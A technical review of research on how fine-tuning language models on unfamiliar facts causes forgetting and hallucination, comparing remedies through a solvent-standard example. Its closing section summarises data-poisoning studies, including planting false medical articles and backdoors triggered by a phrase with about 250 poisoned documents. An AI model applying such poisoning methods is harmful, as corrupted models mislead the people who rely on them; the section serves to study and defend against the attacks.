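Because models learn Unknown facts late, a team can avoid much of the harm by stopping training early. Teams usually measure accuracy on a separate development set after each epoch and keep the version with the highest score. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, this version came after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the Known examples and few of the Unknown ones.

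Early stopping suits a team that wants the style of its training answers and does not need their content. It is of little use for teaching a model the 2025 limits, because it works largely by preventing the model from learning them.

The development set should also test facts that the base model knew and the training data leaves out. If it consists of rephrased training questions, its score will keep rising as the model memorises the new facts, and it won't show what the model is losing. Gekhman and colleagues add that a single stopping point may not suit a dataset with many tasks, since each task can peak at a different time.

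A rule such as "stop after five epochs" does not carry over from one project to another. In the PaLM experiment, an epoch was 48 parameter updates, so accuracy peaked after roughly 240 to 480 updates. Kaplan and colleagues used smaller batches and a larger dataset, so their epochs were about 1,000 updates long. Their learning rate was also five times as high, and their models peaked within the first two epochs.

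Dang and colleagues invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study, and taught a model about 2,000 of them by continued pre-training. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 1,000 of those people and tested it on the other 1,000. In each variant of the training set, they replaced all the questions about one attribute, such as birth years, with questions about people the model had never encountered. After one epoch, accuracy on that attribute was on average 52% lower, in relative terms, than for a model fine-tuned only on known people.

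This comparison probably overstates the harm from unknown facts. The comparison model had practised on known birth years and the variant had not, so part of the gap may come from that lack of practice. The model had also learned its "known" facts shortly before, from a few dozen rephrasings at most, and such facts may be easier to overwrite than those from ordinary pre-training. When the team used real facts from Wikidata, the loss was still large, at 37%, so short training alone does not guarantee safety.

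The same experiments show that the overall share of unknown facts in a dataset can be a poor guide to how much harm it does. With the number of unknown facts about one attribute held constant, the damage was much worse when the dataset contained no known facts about that attribute. A dataset could therefore be 95% familiar to the model and still do harm if the unfamiliar 5% includes every question about exposure limits.

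### Forgetting with and without unknown facts

Kaplan and colleagues ran a cleaner version of the PaLM experiment, using only the two extreme categories. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on other HighlyKnown facts, so nearly every wrong answer was about something the model had previously got right.

Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format. As it then learned the Unknown facts, accuracy fell by about 15 points, levelling off once the model had learned nearly all of them. When the team left the Unknown facts out, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop. Freezing parts of the model also reduced forgetting, but only to the extent that it kept the model from learning new facts.

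Two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, ended 11 to 12 points below the versions trained without Unknown facts. Both lost 18 to 19 points on MaybeKnown facts. Weaker knowledge seems to be easier to disrupt. This is a problem for domain models, because a base model is unlikely to know many clauses of a standard well.

Training only on HighlyKnown facts also made the small Qwen model worse at recalling facts it knew only weakly. It could answer about 15% of the WeaklyKnown questions before fine-tuning, 4 to 5% after training on HighlyKnown facts alone, and about 14% after training on the full mix. The team suggests that practising only on easy facts makes hard ones less accessible. These percentages are small, but the drop is another reason not to train only on what the model knows best.

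### Three explanations

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why teaching a model one fact might worsen its answers about others. The first is that the model learns to guess, because every training question comes with an answer whether or not the model knows it. The second is that the model has limited capacity, so new facts displace old ones. The third is interference between similar entities. A model represents similar names in similar ways, so changing its answer for one town also shifts its answers for towns with similar names.

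These explanations predict different patterns of harm. If the cause is guessing, any unknown fact should do about the same harm, whatever its subject. If it is capacity, harm should grow with the number of facts. If it is interference, harm should depend on how closely the new names resemble names the model has already learned.

Kaplan and colleagues tested these predictions by inventing places and assigning each to a real country. They made some names by recombining pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions had the same wording for both kinds of name, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases. They varied the number of invented places from a thousand to a million.

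Accuracy on real places that the model had known fell by 39 points after training on a million name-like places, but by at most 4 points after training on a million random identifiers. Limited capacity cannot easily explain this difference, because both sets contained the same number of facts. Learned guessing cannot easily explain it either, because both sets trained the model equally often to answer questions about places it had never encountered.

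The team then made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place name with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of the invented names were to those of real cities. With 10,000 places of each kind, the model forgot more when this similarity was higher.

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known places |
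|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Changing the answers made little difference. When the team replaced the real countries with invented names or random codes, training on a million name-like places still caused a drop of 38 to 41 points, and training on a million identifiers still caused a drop of 4.

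This is good evidence for interference, though it comes from a single kind of question. Guessing might also explain the result if a model could learn to guess only when a name looks like an obscure town, which would leave its answers about the identifiers unaffected and produce a similar gradient. But the model had known the test places firmly, so this explanation would also have to account for why it started guessing about them.

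### A simple memory model

Kaplan and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of interference. It treats the model's factual knowledge as a matrix $W$ that links subjects to answers. Each subject $x$ has a vector $k_x$, its key, and each answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$. The score of answer $y$ for subject $x$ is

$$s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x,$$

and the model gives the answer with the highest score. For Milan, that is Italy.

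Now suppose the model trains on a new fact with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$, such as Bergadena and Greece. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j)\,k_{x_j}^\top,$$

where $\bar{u}_j$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The step raises the score of Greece for Bergadena and lowers the scores of other answers. But the model uses the same matrix for Milan, whose scores change by

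$$\Delta s_y(x_h) = \eta\; u_y^\top (u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j)\,\times\, k_{x_j}^\top k_{x_h},$$

with $x_h$ standing for Milan. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. If it is zero, learning about Bergadena leaves Milan alone. If it is large, Milan also moves towards Greece.

Suppose the model scores Italy 2 points above Greece for Milan, and each new Greek town would reduce this lead by 0.5 if its key were identical to Milan's. With an overlap of 0.7, each town reduces the lead by 0.35, so six towns are enough to make the model place Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.05, it takes more than 80 towns.

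Real training sets assign towns to many countries, so the shifts partly cancel out. What remains depends on the sum of the squared overlaps between the new subjects and the old one,

$$S_h = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \left(k_{x_j}^\top k_{x_h}\right)^2,$$

where $M$ is the number of new facts. The chance of forgetting rises with $S_h$ and with the learning rate, and falls with the lead of the correct answer. This fits the larger losses on MaybeKnown facts, whose correct answers presumably have smaller leads.

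The model explains the ordering in the table but fits less well when the number of facts also changes. If the measured similarities stand in for the overlaps, 10,000 recombined names give $S_h = 10{,}000 \times 0.71^2$, or about 5,000. A million identifiers give $1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.45^2$, or about 200,000, so the identifiers should cause far more forgetting. In the experiment, they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the recombined names. Perhaps the measured similarities include a component that all names share and that has little to do with stored facts.

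The derivation also assumes that keys stay fixed during training, but the team's own measurements show that the representations of known places move. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative, and it is best read that way. It shows how overlap could cause forgetting, but it is not a sound basis for calculating a safe number of new facts.

### Guessing, wording and unrelated questions

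Interference does not rule out learned guessing, because the two may cause different errors. The experiment with invented places measured lost knowledge, but not how often a model makes up answers to questions it could never answer, where a habit of guessing would cause most of its harm.

Wee and Baghdadi had LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters answer trivia questions. They kept each model's correct answers as labels and replaced its wrong ones with "I don't know", then trained the smaller model on each set of labels. The smaller model gave on average 125% more wrong answers to new questions when trained on the larger model's labels than when trained on its own.

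The labels from the larger model also contained fewer examples of "I don't know", so the smaller model may have learned to answer more often. In total across the five training lengths, the larger model's labels led to 3,937 more wrong answers and 3,935 more correct ones. A set of labels with the same number of "I don't know" answers, placed on questions the smaller model could not answer, would show whether the mismatch in knowledge has an effect beyond making the model answer more often.

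Gekhman and colleagues favour the guessing explanation because the harm spread to other kinds of question. For example, training a model on the locations of unfamiliar places can make it worse at naming the founders of companies. In their regression, the penalty for learned Unknown facts was 8.3 on the kinds of question in the training data and 3.0 on seven kinds absent from it. Interference could also cause this weaker effect, since the keys of towns and companies may overlap a little. Nobody measured those overlaps, so the result fits both explanations.

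The wording of training questions also affects how well a model retains what it knows. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts through questions such as whether a person's birth year is an odd number, then tested it on known people with variants of those questions. Performance fell by 17% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, such as whether the year is even, and by only 7% on questions with the same meaning but very different wording. If this holds generally, a dataset in which every question begins "What is the exposure limit for" could impair a model's recall of limits it already knows more than a dataset with varied phrasing would.

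The team traces this to attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier words. After training on unknown facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name and more to the surrounding words. A penalty that kept the attention layers close to their original behaviour reduced the harm. But on real-world questions, accuracy improved under the penalty even though attention to the names fell further, so weaker attention to names cannot be the whole cause. This mechanism is also compatible with interference, which may operate through shared wording as well as similar names.

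### Long answers, standards and larger models

Nearly all this evidence comes from questions that can be answered in a few words. A domain model often writes several paragraphs, which mix unknown and familiar claims.

Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset with longer answers. Accuracy on facts the model already knew before training started at 82%, rose to 87% and ended at 80%. The team emphasises the 7-point fall from the peak, but the test had only 229 questions, and the net loss from start to finish was about six questions. The team also ran no comparison without the unknown facts, so it is unclear whether those facts caused the decline.

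Becker and colleagues give stronger evidence. They rewrote training answers to remove claims the base model could not recall, and a fact-checking system could then confirm 56% of the claims in the trained model's biographies, up from 36%. But much of the gain came from the model writing less. It refused to write about 252 of the 500 people, compared with 4 after ordinary training, and produced only half as many confirmed claims. They report that the effect also appeared when they changed only the share of known claims, which suggests that familiarity matters in long answers too.

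There is no direct test for standards, and there are reasons to expect both more and less harm. Clauses have similar wording and regulate solvents with similar names, so interference could be strong. Li and colleagues note that facts in specialised datasets are more closely connected than those in their trivia questions and might change more during fine-tuning. In a dataset built from a new edition, every fact of a particular kind may also be unknown to the model, which was the most damaging case in the experiments with invented people. But close connections might help a model learn new rules with less training, because it could build on related ones.

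A new edition also changes facts that the model already knows. Gekhman and colleagues avoided invented facts about real subjects, partly because these might overwrite existing knowledge instead of adding to it. Replacing a limit of 50 ppm with 20 ppm is meant to overwrite existing knowledge, and their results do not show whether the model would still give the correct limits for other solvents afterward.

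The largest model in any of these experiments had 32 billion parameters, and none was a leading commercial model. A larger model knows more, so a given dataset should contain fewer facts unknown to it, but each unknown fact may or may not do less harm. Kaplan and colleagues saw somewhat less forgetting in their larger models. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, replacing one attribute with unknown facts still cut accuracy on that attribute by 74% in the 32-billion-parameter model after one epoch, compared with 81% in an 8-billion-parameter model. The two teams used different data and training settings, so their results are not directly comparable, but they give no basis for assuming that size solves the problem.

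Kaplan and colleagues tested only models that answer without reasoning at length first. When such a model answers wrongly after fine-tuning, it may have lost the fact, or it may only be unable to retrieve it directly any longer. Reasoning might recover the fact in the second case, so it is also uncertain whether the findings apply to models that reason at length before answering.

An experiment on a real standard could settle much of this. A team would fine-tune a current model on correct labels from a new edition, and a copy of it on the same number of labels from clauses the model already knew. The team would then test both models on unchanged clauses that neither training set covered. If the first model did worse, the new facts would be the likely cause, and the team could estimate roughly how much accuracy was lost per new rule.

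## Adding domain knowledge without more hallucination

A team that fine-tunes a model on the solvent standard may only want terse, regulatory answers, or it may also want the model to know the 2025 limits. If it only wants the style, it can keep the model from learning facts that are new to it and so avoid damaging what the model already knows. If it also wants the model to know the limits, it needs a way to teach them without damaging other knowledge, or it can keep them in a document and train the model to read them from there.

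### Keeping labels within what the model knows

Becker and colleagues compared four ways of restricting labels to facts the base model knows. They applied each one to the same 3,468 crowd-written answers and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on the results.

FLAME, a method from 2024, replaces human-written training answers with answers generated by the base model. The prompt for each answer includes a few similar questions with human answers as examples. Requests that need no stored knowledge, such as summarising a given text, keep their human answers. The base model also fabricates information, and FLAME then trains it on those fabrications, because the method depends on the model generating only information it has already learned.

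UNIT-cut, from 2025, shortens the human answer instead. Software splits the answer into atomic claims, calculates the probability the base model assigns to each claim in its context, and deletes the improbable ones. This takes little compute, but the probability also depends on a claim's wording and position, so the software may delete a known fact because it is phrased unusually.

Becker and colleagues designed the other two methods. Evidence Rewrite adds a fact check to FLAME. The base model writes an answer and then a longer version of it. GPT-4o-mini splits the longer version into claims, checks each one against Wikipedia passages, and writes a new answer from the supported claims.

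Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer. GPT-5-mini splits it into claims and applies the team's five-question test to each claim that requires stored knowledge. It then rewrites the training answer without the claims the base model cannot consistently recall. Both methods replace the answer with a refusal if too little is left.

The team then asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

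| Training labels | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

FActScore averages the share of supported claims over all 500 requests and counts a refusal as 100% supported, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Recall Rewrite's score of 76.4 is the average over 252 refusals, each counted as 100%, and 248 biographies that average only about 52%.

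The share of claims supported excludes refusals, but it still overstates Recall Rewrite's improvement because the two models wrote about different people. The Recall Rewrite model refused to write about 252 people, and for 224 of them, fewer than 40% of the ordinary model's claims were true. On the 248 people both models covered, the ordinary model averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, and the Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 and 8.0. The share of true claims for these people therefore rose from about 49% to 56%. Overall, the share rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, but about 12 of those 20 points came from declining the hard cases.

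Declining them may be what a team wants. Judging by the figures, false claims fell from roughly 9,000 to 2,000, while supported claims fell by about 2,500. That could be worthwhile for advice on solvent exposure, but FActScore alone would not show the loss of supported claims. Some refusals were also inappropriate. On a test split evenly between ordinary questions and questions about things that don't exist, the model refused 79% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 51% after ordinary training. But 37% of its refusals were of answerable questions, up from 32%.

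Much of the gain depends on the refusals in the training data. Recall Rewrite turned 302 of the training answers into refusals. A model trained with only 100 of these refusals declined to write 66 biographies, and 43.9% of its claims were supported. That share is slightly lower than UNIT-cut's, and UNIT-cut also produced far more supported claims. A team that wants its model to keep answering may therefore do better with UNIT-cut, which is also simpler.

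Refusal examples alone were not enough, though. In another experiment, the team kept 302 refusals and 1,777 answers in every training set and varied the share of known claims in the answers. With only known claims, the trained model refused to write 214 biographies, and 51.8% of the claims it made were supported. With equal numbers of known and unknown claims, it refused 13, and support fell to 39.5%, hardly better than the 39.1% with only unknown claims. The answers with more unknown claims were also somewhat shorter, which the team did not control for. Still, the result suggests that filtering out only some of the unknown claims may achieve little.

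The pattern was similar for OLMo 3 7B, an open model from another developer. Recall Rewrite raised the share of its claims that were supported from 37.3% to 47.3%. However, refusals rose from 3 to 120, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,347 to 3,730.

Recall Rewrite also deletes true statements. One human answer correctly said that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model answered every time with 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the method removed the claim. If a base model knows only the 2014 edition of the solvent standard, Recall Rewrite will delete "20 ppm" from a correct label and keep "50 ppm" in an outdated one.

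Some deletions were mistakes. The method removed about 19% of the deleted claims only because the base model had not confirmed them clearly enough, even though no answer contradicted them. Seven training answers became refusals although the method had removed nothing from them.

### Training only the attention layers

A team that only wants to teach a model a style can also keep the labels unchanged and restrict which parameters training changes. Language models contain attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and seem to store many facts. Kaplan and colleagues froze one type of layer or the other and repeated their experiment on the small Qwen model, with the same mix of known and unknown facts.

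| Parameters trained | Known facts in the training data | Unknown facts in the training data | Known facts outside the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.0% | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 99.7% | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 94.6% | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, without unknown facts in the data | 99.9% | not applicable | 95.8% |

When only the attention layers were trained, the model learned the question format and kept nearly all its old knowledge, but it learned almost none of the new facts. This makes the method attractive for teaching style. It doesn't require testing what the model knows or deleting anything from the labels.

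In *Beyond QA Pairs*, Ratnakar, Talasila and colleagues (2025) expected a similar division for LoRA, since teams often apply it mainly to attention layers. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on data from a data-centre company's web pages. After training on 1,000 examples of matching a customer's needs to a product, the model chose correctly in 70 of 100 cases, up from 30. The prompt listed the products, so the model only had to learn how to choose among them.

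Training on conceptual question-answer pairs, such as "What is a patch panel?", led to higher scores than training on facts about particular sites, with averages of 4.02 and 3.62 from one judge model. But each model was tested on its own kind of question, and the conceptual questions may have been easier, since a general model could probably define a patch panel without the extra training.

### Learning new facts with self-distillation

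If the model has to learn the new limits, freezing the layers that learn them is no help. Kaplan and colleagues instead trained all the parameters and added a penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model, a method they call self-distillation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda D(\theta)$$

The first term is the usual loss on the training answers, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty $D$. The earlier copy, $\theta_1$, is the model after one epoch on known facts only, when it has learned the question format and little else. At each token of the training answer, the penalty compares the two models' probabilities:

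$$D(\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tau^2\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p^{\tau}_{\theta_1}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, p^{\tau}_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the comparison focuses on the most likely tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$.

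The penalty applies to the new facts too, so one might expect it to stop the model from learning them. A simple case shows why it need not. Take an answer of one token and set $\lambda = \tau = 1$. Let $p$ be the probability that the model in training gives the answer, and $q$ the probability from the earlier copy. The ordinary loss has slope $p - 1$ with respect to the answer's score, and the penalty adds $p - q$. The two pushes balance when

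$$(p - 1) + (p - q) = 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p = \frac{1+q}{2}.$$

If the earlier copy gave "20" a probability of 0.02, training now raises it to 0.51 instead of towards 1. That is enough to make "20" the most likely answer, and the training example then stops changing parameters that other facts share. With $\tau = 0.5$ the probability settles at a different value, but never below one half. This calculation is only a rough guide because it treats each fact separately. It does suggest that teams should test sampled answers, since the model could still give the old limit nearly half the time.

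In the experiment, accuracy on known facts outside the training data fell about 2 points from its peak, to 91%, compared with a drop of about 15 points, to 78%, in ordinary fine-tuning. The model learned nearly as many of the new facts as it did with ordinary fine-tuning, with a gap of less than 1.5 points.

Methods that act on the parameters directly did much worse. Kaplan and colleagues tried several, including LoRA, stronger weight decay (which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero) and a penalty on moving away from earlier parameter values. All ended between 78% and 84% on the known facts. LoRA is therefore not a reliable way to prevent forgetting.

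The team also measured how far the model's internal representations of known places moved while it learned 10,000 invented, name-like places. The representations drifted by about 11% under ordinary training and about 5% with self-distillation. Learning random identifiers also caused a drift of about 5%. This fits the view that interference between similar names causes the forgetting and that self-distillation suppresses it.

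Both remedies also helped on Alpaca, the instruction dataset with longer answers.

| Training on Alpaca | Answers preferred by a judge model | Known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

The gap between ordinary fine-tuning and self-distillation on known facts is about 13 of 229 questions. These results also measure only old facts and general answer quality, so they don't show whether the model learned the new facts in Alpaca.

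"Self-distillation" has another meaning in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), where the teacher is the same model with the correct answer in its prompt. The student answers without seeing the correct answer, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's at each token of the student's answer. The student therefore learns a label's content in words it might have used itself. In a test on choosing software tools, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the tasks unaided and all of them with the answer in its prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues report that models learned more and forgot less with this method than with ordinary fine-tuning. Their tests included facts about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended.

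This version requires a model that can restate an answer accurately, which small models often cannot do. In *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on science (including chemistry), tool use and medicine. Shenfeld and colleagues' method averaged 44.1% on the new tasks, compared with 52.2% for ordinary fine-tuning.

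Koh and colleagues got 56.4% by first having a somewhat larger model of the same family rewrite the training answers, and keeping only rewrites whose final answer matched the original label. On 14 tests of older abilities, the small models lost about one point on average, versus two after ordinary fine-tuning. The tests mostly measured skills, so they don't show how well such rewrites would teach the clauses of a new standard.

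### Training a model to answer from documents

A domain model that uses retrieval does not need to store the facts. Fine-tuning can then teach it to find the right passage among those supplied and ignore the others.

In *Document Retrieval Augmented Fine-Tuning (DRAFT) for safety-critical software assessments* (2025), Bolton, Sheikhfathollahi and colleagues trained a model to help assessors judge whether railway software meets the European standard EN 50716. For each question, their system searches both the software project's documents and the standard.

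The team made most of the training questions by turning "shall" clauses into questions about whether the project documents contain the required evidence. GPT-4o matched these questions to passages from real projects, then wrote each answer from one to four relevant passages, with step-by-step reasoning and verbatim quotations. Finally, the team added irrelevant passages to the prompts without changing the answers, to teach the model to ignore such passages.

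According to the paper, the clauses came from EN 50128, which EN 50716 has replaced. Unless the paper names the wrong standard by mistake, some questions may ask for evidence that the current standard no longer requires.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 3,422 examples raised its average mark on 56 test questions from 6.50 to 6.98 out of 10. The versions with and without fine-tuning used the same retrieval system, and the test questions and project were new to both. A software assessor marked the answers without knowing which version had written them. But the difference and the test were both small, and the team doubts that fine-tuning is always worth the cost for organisations with access to the best models.

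Assessors checked about a tenth of the training labels. They changed around 30% of these, including around 5% that needed major changes. The team judged this error rate low enough to leave the rest unchecked. If the sample was typical, about 900 of the unchecked labels needed some change and about 150 a major one. Requiring a model to quote its evidence makes errors easier to find, but only when someone checks the labels.

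Lewis, White and colleagues (2025), in *Winning Big with Small Models*, trained Llama-3-8B to answer questions from a Samsung television manual. They compared crowdsourced with synthetic data, but people wrote only the questions in the crowdsourced data, and Llama-3 wrote the answers. For the synthetic sets, Llama-3 or GPT-4o wrote the questions as well, using the same sections of the manual. GPT-4o then corrected the answers in all the sets discussed below.

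Three annotators judged the trained models' answers to 100 human-written questions. Half of the questions came from online forums, and these often could not be answered from the manual. The annotators counted any information from outside the manual as a hallucination, and an appropriate "I don't know" as a good answer.

| Training data | Hallucinations | Good answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 75 |
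| Crowdsourced questions | 13 | 70 |
| Synthetic, from GPT-4o | 9 | 78 |
| Synthetic, from Llama-3 | 7 | 82 |
| Synthetic, from Llama-3, with added refusals | 6 | 91 |

Synthetic data did better than crowdsourced data, but the difference (7 versus 13 in 100) could easily be due to chance. The only statistically significant improvement over the untrained model was the rise in good answers from 75 to 91.

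For that version, the team copied 100 training questions, replaced the correct passage with a random one and had Llama-3 write the answers. These answers, such as one stating that the supplied section contains nothing about selecting Dynamic mode, trained the model to report when retrieval had failed. Random passages are easy to recognise as irrelevant, however. A team working with standards would also need training examples with passages that look relevant but are wrong, such as one about the right solvent from the wrong edition.

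Labels from Llama-3 worked about as well as labels from the stronger GPT-4o, perhaps because a model learns more safely from text that resembles its own. Lewis and colleagues tested this with two mixtures of synthetic data, each taking half its pairs from each generator. One mixture used pairs that were relatively predictable to Llama-3, and the other used relatively surprising ones. Training on the predictable mixture led to 91.0% supported claims, significantly more than the 88.3% from the surprising one. Koh and colleagues likewise found that models forgot more when training moved their output further from its original distribution. Neither result separates the effect of unfamiliar wording from that of unfamiliar facts.

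### Retrieval alone and continued pre-training

Retrieval without fine-tuning is a natural baseline. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, tested older models with 7 billion parameters on events from 2024, which their training data did not cover. Each multiple-choice question had four options and required several facts. Instruction-tuned Llama-2 got 33% right unaided, 39% after continued pre-training on descriptions of the events, 75% with retrieval and 88% after supervised fine-tuning.

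The 88% is weak evidence that fine-tuning is the best way to add knowledge. The fine-tuned model had a new output layer that could only choose among the options. It was also trained on thousands of similar questions, while the model with retrieval was given three examples. Two generator models wrote the training and test questions from the same event descriptions, so many test questions may have asked about facts in the training set. The comparison between retrieval and continued pre-training is fairer, because both used the same scoring method and neither involved training on such questions.

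*Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) found the same order with 117 recent news articles and questions that required written answers. Plain continued pre-training helped little. It worked much better when the training text also included varied rewrites of each article, which the model could write itself. Retrieving the single best-matching article worked almost as well as always supplying the correct one, but retrieving five short pieces instead was much worse.

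On tests unrelated to the news, retrieval often reduced accuracy more than training did, presumably because it put irrelevant articles into the prompt. A team could avoid some of this loss by retrieving only when a question concerns its domain.

Continued pre-training can also damage an assistant's ability to answer questions. In *IKnow* (2025), training all the parameters of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on raw documents cut its score on one question-answering test from 34.7 to 0.2. Using LoRA instead raised the score from 34.7 to 37.2. Neither method changed the score on a science test much. The drop probably reflects lost instruction-following more than lost facts, because training all the parameters on text formatted as instructions avoided it.

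If the retrieval software finds the wrong passage, the model will "faithfully quote" it (*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, 2026). For example, a search that returns the 2014 edition of the solvent standard will produce a well-cited answer of 50 ppm. Software can prevent this by filtering passages by date, as Prior and colleagues did for German statutes, but only if someone has recorded each passage's edition.

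### Which remedy suits which aim

Training only the attention layers is probably the best first attempt for a team that just wants a regulatory style, because it needs no filtering. Recall Rewrite is worth the extra steps if the team also wants more refusals and can accept fewer correct answers. If the model must give the 2025 limits from memory, self-distillation has the best evidence, although nobody has tested it on a standard. If documents can be supplied with each question, retrieval suits rules that change. The gain from DRAFT was small, which is a reason to try an untuned model first.

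None of these methods corrects a false label. Suppose a hobbyist's page misprints the new limit of 20 ppm as 200 ppm, and a training label copies the error. Self-distillation will teach the wrong limit just as it would teach the right one. Recall Rewrite will probably delete the 200 ppm figure because it is unfamiliar, but it will keep the false claim that workshops with open doors are exempt, because that claim is familiar. If the larger model in Koh and colleagues' method writes the correct limit, their filter will discard the rewrite because it doesn't match the label. Evidence Rewrite checks claims against a source, but it drops the ones that fail instead of correcting them, and a source with the same misprint would confirm the error.

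## What unverified sources bring in

A check against a source is only as reliable as the source, and many teams train on unverified pages, meaning pages whose accuracy nobody has checked. An unverified source may still be entirely correct. A wrong source contains a false statement, and even official texts can be wrong, like the French version of Directive 2002/15/EC. An anonymous source has no known author, but it can still be verified, for example when an engineer checks an unsigned table of limits row by row. A summary of the solvent standard signed by a well-known consultant is unverified if nobody has compared it with the clauses.

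In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) sorted the parts of The Pile, a large public collection of training text, into two groups. They called a part "stable" if experts, officials or other moderators controlled what went in, and "vulnerable" if almost anyone could add text. Medical papers from PubMed and documents from the European Parliament count as stable. Common Crawl, a copy of much of the open web, counts as vulnerable, as do GitHub and Stack Exchange.

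This rule measures how hard it is to insert a falsehood into a source, not how accurate the source is. Project Gutenberg's old books count as stable because nobody can corrupt them now, although the team notes that their medical information may be outdated.

### Outdated summaries and commercial slant

A consultant's page from 2016 that gives the solvent limit as 50 ppm was correct when it was published. The limit is now 20 ppm, but the page's owner has no duty to take it down. Older pages have also had more time to be copied. A search may therefore return more pages with the old limit than with the current one, and a team that settles disagreements by majority would then choose the old limit.

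Commercial slant is harder to spot because every number on a page can be right. Suppose the solvent standard lets employers choose how to meet the limit. A company that sells extraction fans might write that workshops "need forced ventilation to comply with the 20 ppm limit". A label based on this page would give the correct limit along with a requirement that doesn't exist. Other fan companies have the same reason to make this claim, so collecting more of their pages strengthens the error instead of averaging it out. A comparison with clause 6 would reveal the extra requirement.

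### Planted falsehoods

Some people poison training data, which means they deliberately add examples to change what a model does. Alber and colleagues tested this by training medical models with 1.3 or 4 billion parameters from scratch on The Pile, with articles containing false medical claims mixed in. In the most diluted test, the false articles made up 0.001% of the training text, or about one million of 100 billion tokens. That took only 2,000 articles, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

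The team had the models continue plain phrases, such as a medical term followed by "treatment", and read hundreds of the results. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful continuations increased by 4.8% at the 0.001% level. The effect is modest, but it came from one token in every 100,000.

Models trained on false medical articles did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. Medical exams cover thousands of topics and the false articles covered few, so a broad exam could miss the damage. A team that suspects a source should test the source's specific claims. Later repairs may also fail, as Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025) reports that neither further adjustment after training nor retrieval solved the problem.

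Alber and colleagues had more success checking the model's output. Their software used GPT-4 to turn each passage into simple statements linking two medical concepts, then looked these up in a database of 416,302 relationships drawn from the medical literature. It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, although roughly one in five of its warnings was a false alarm. The method depends heavily on the database. A second database, built mainly to link synonyms, contained so few other relationships that only about 11% of harmless statements could be found in it. Negations needed a separate step because the databases record almost only positive relationships. A similar check for standards would need a verified table of limits and special care with exceptions.

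Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how much poisoned text an attacker needs. They were mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They tested backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. These backdoors made the model write gibberish.

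The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and generally gave larger models more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although these made up only 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

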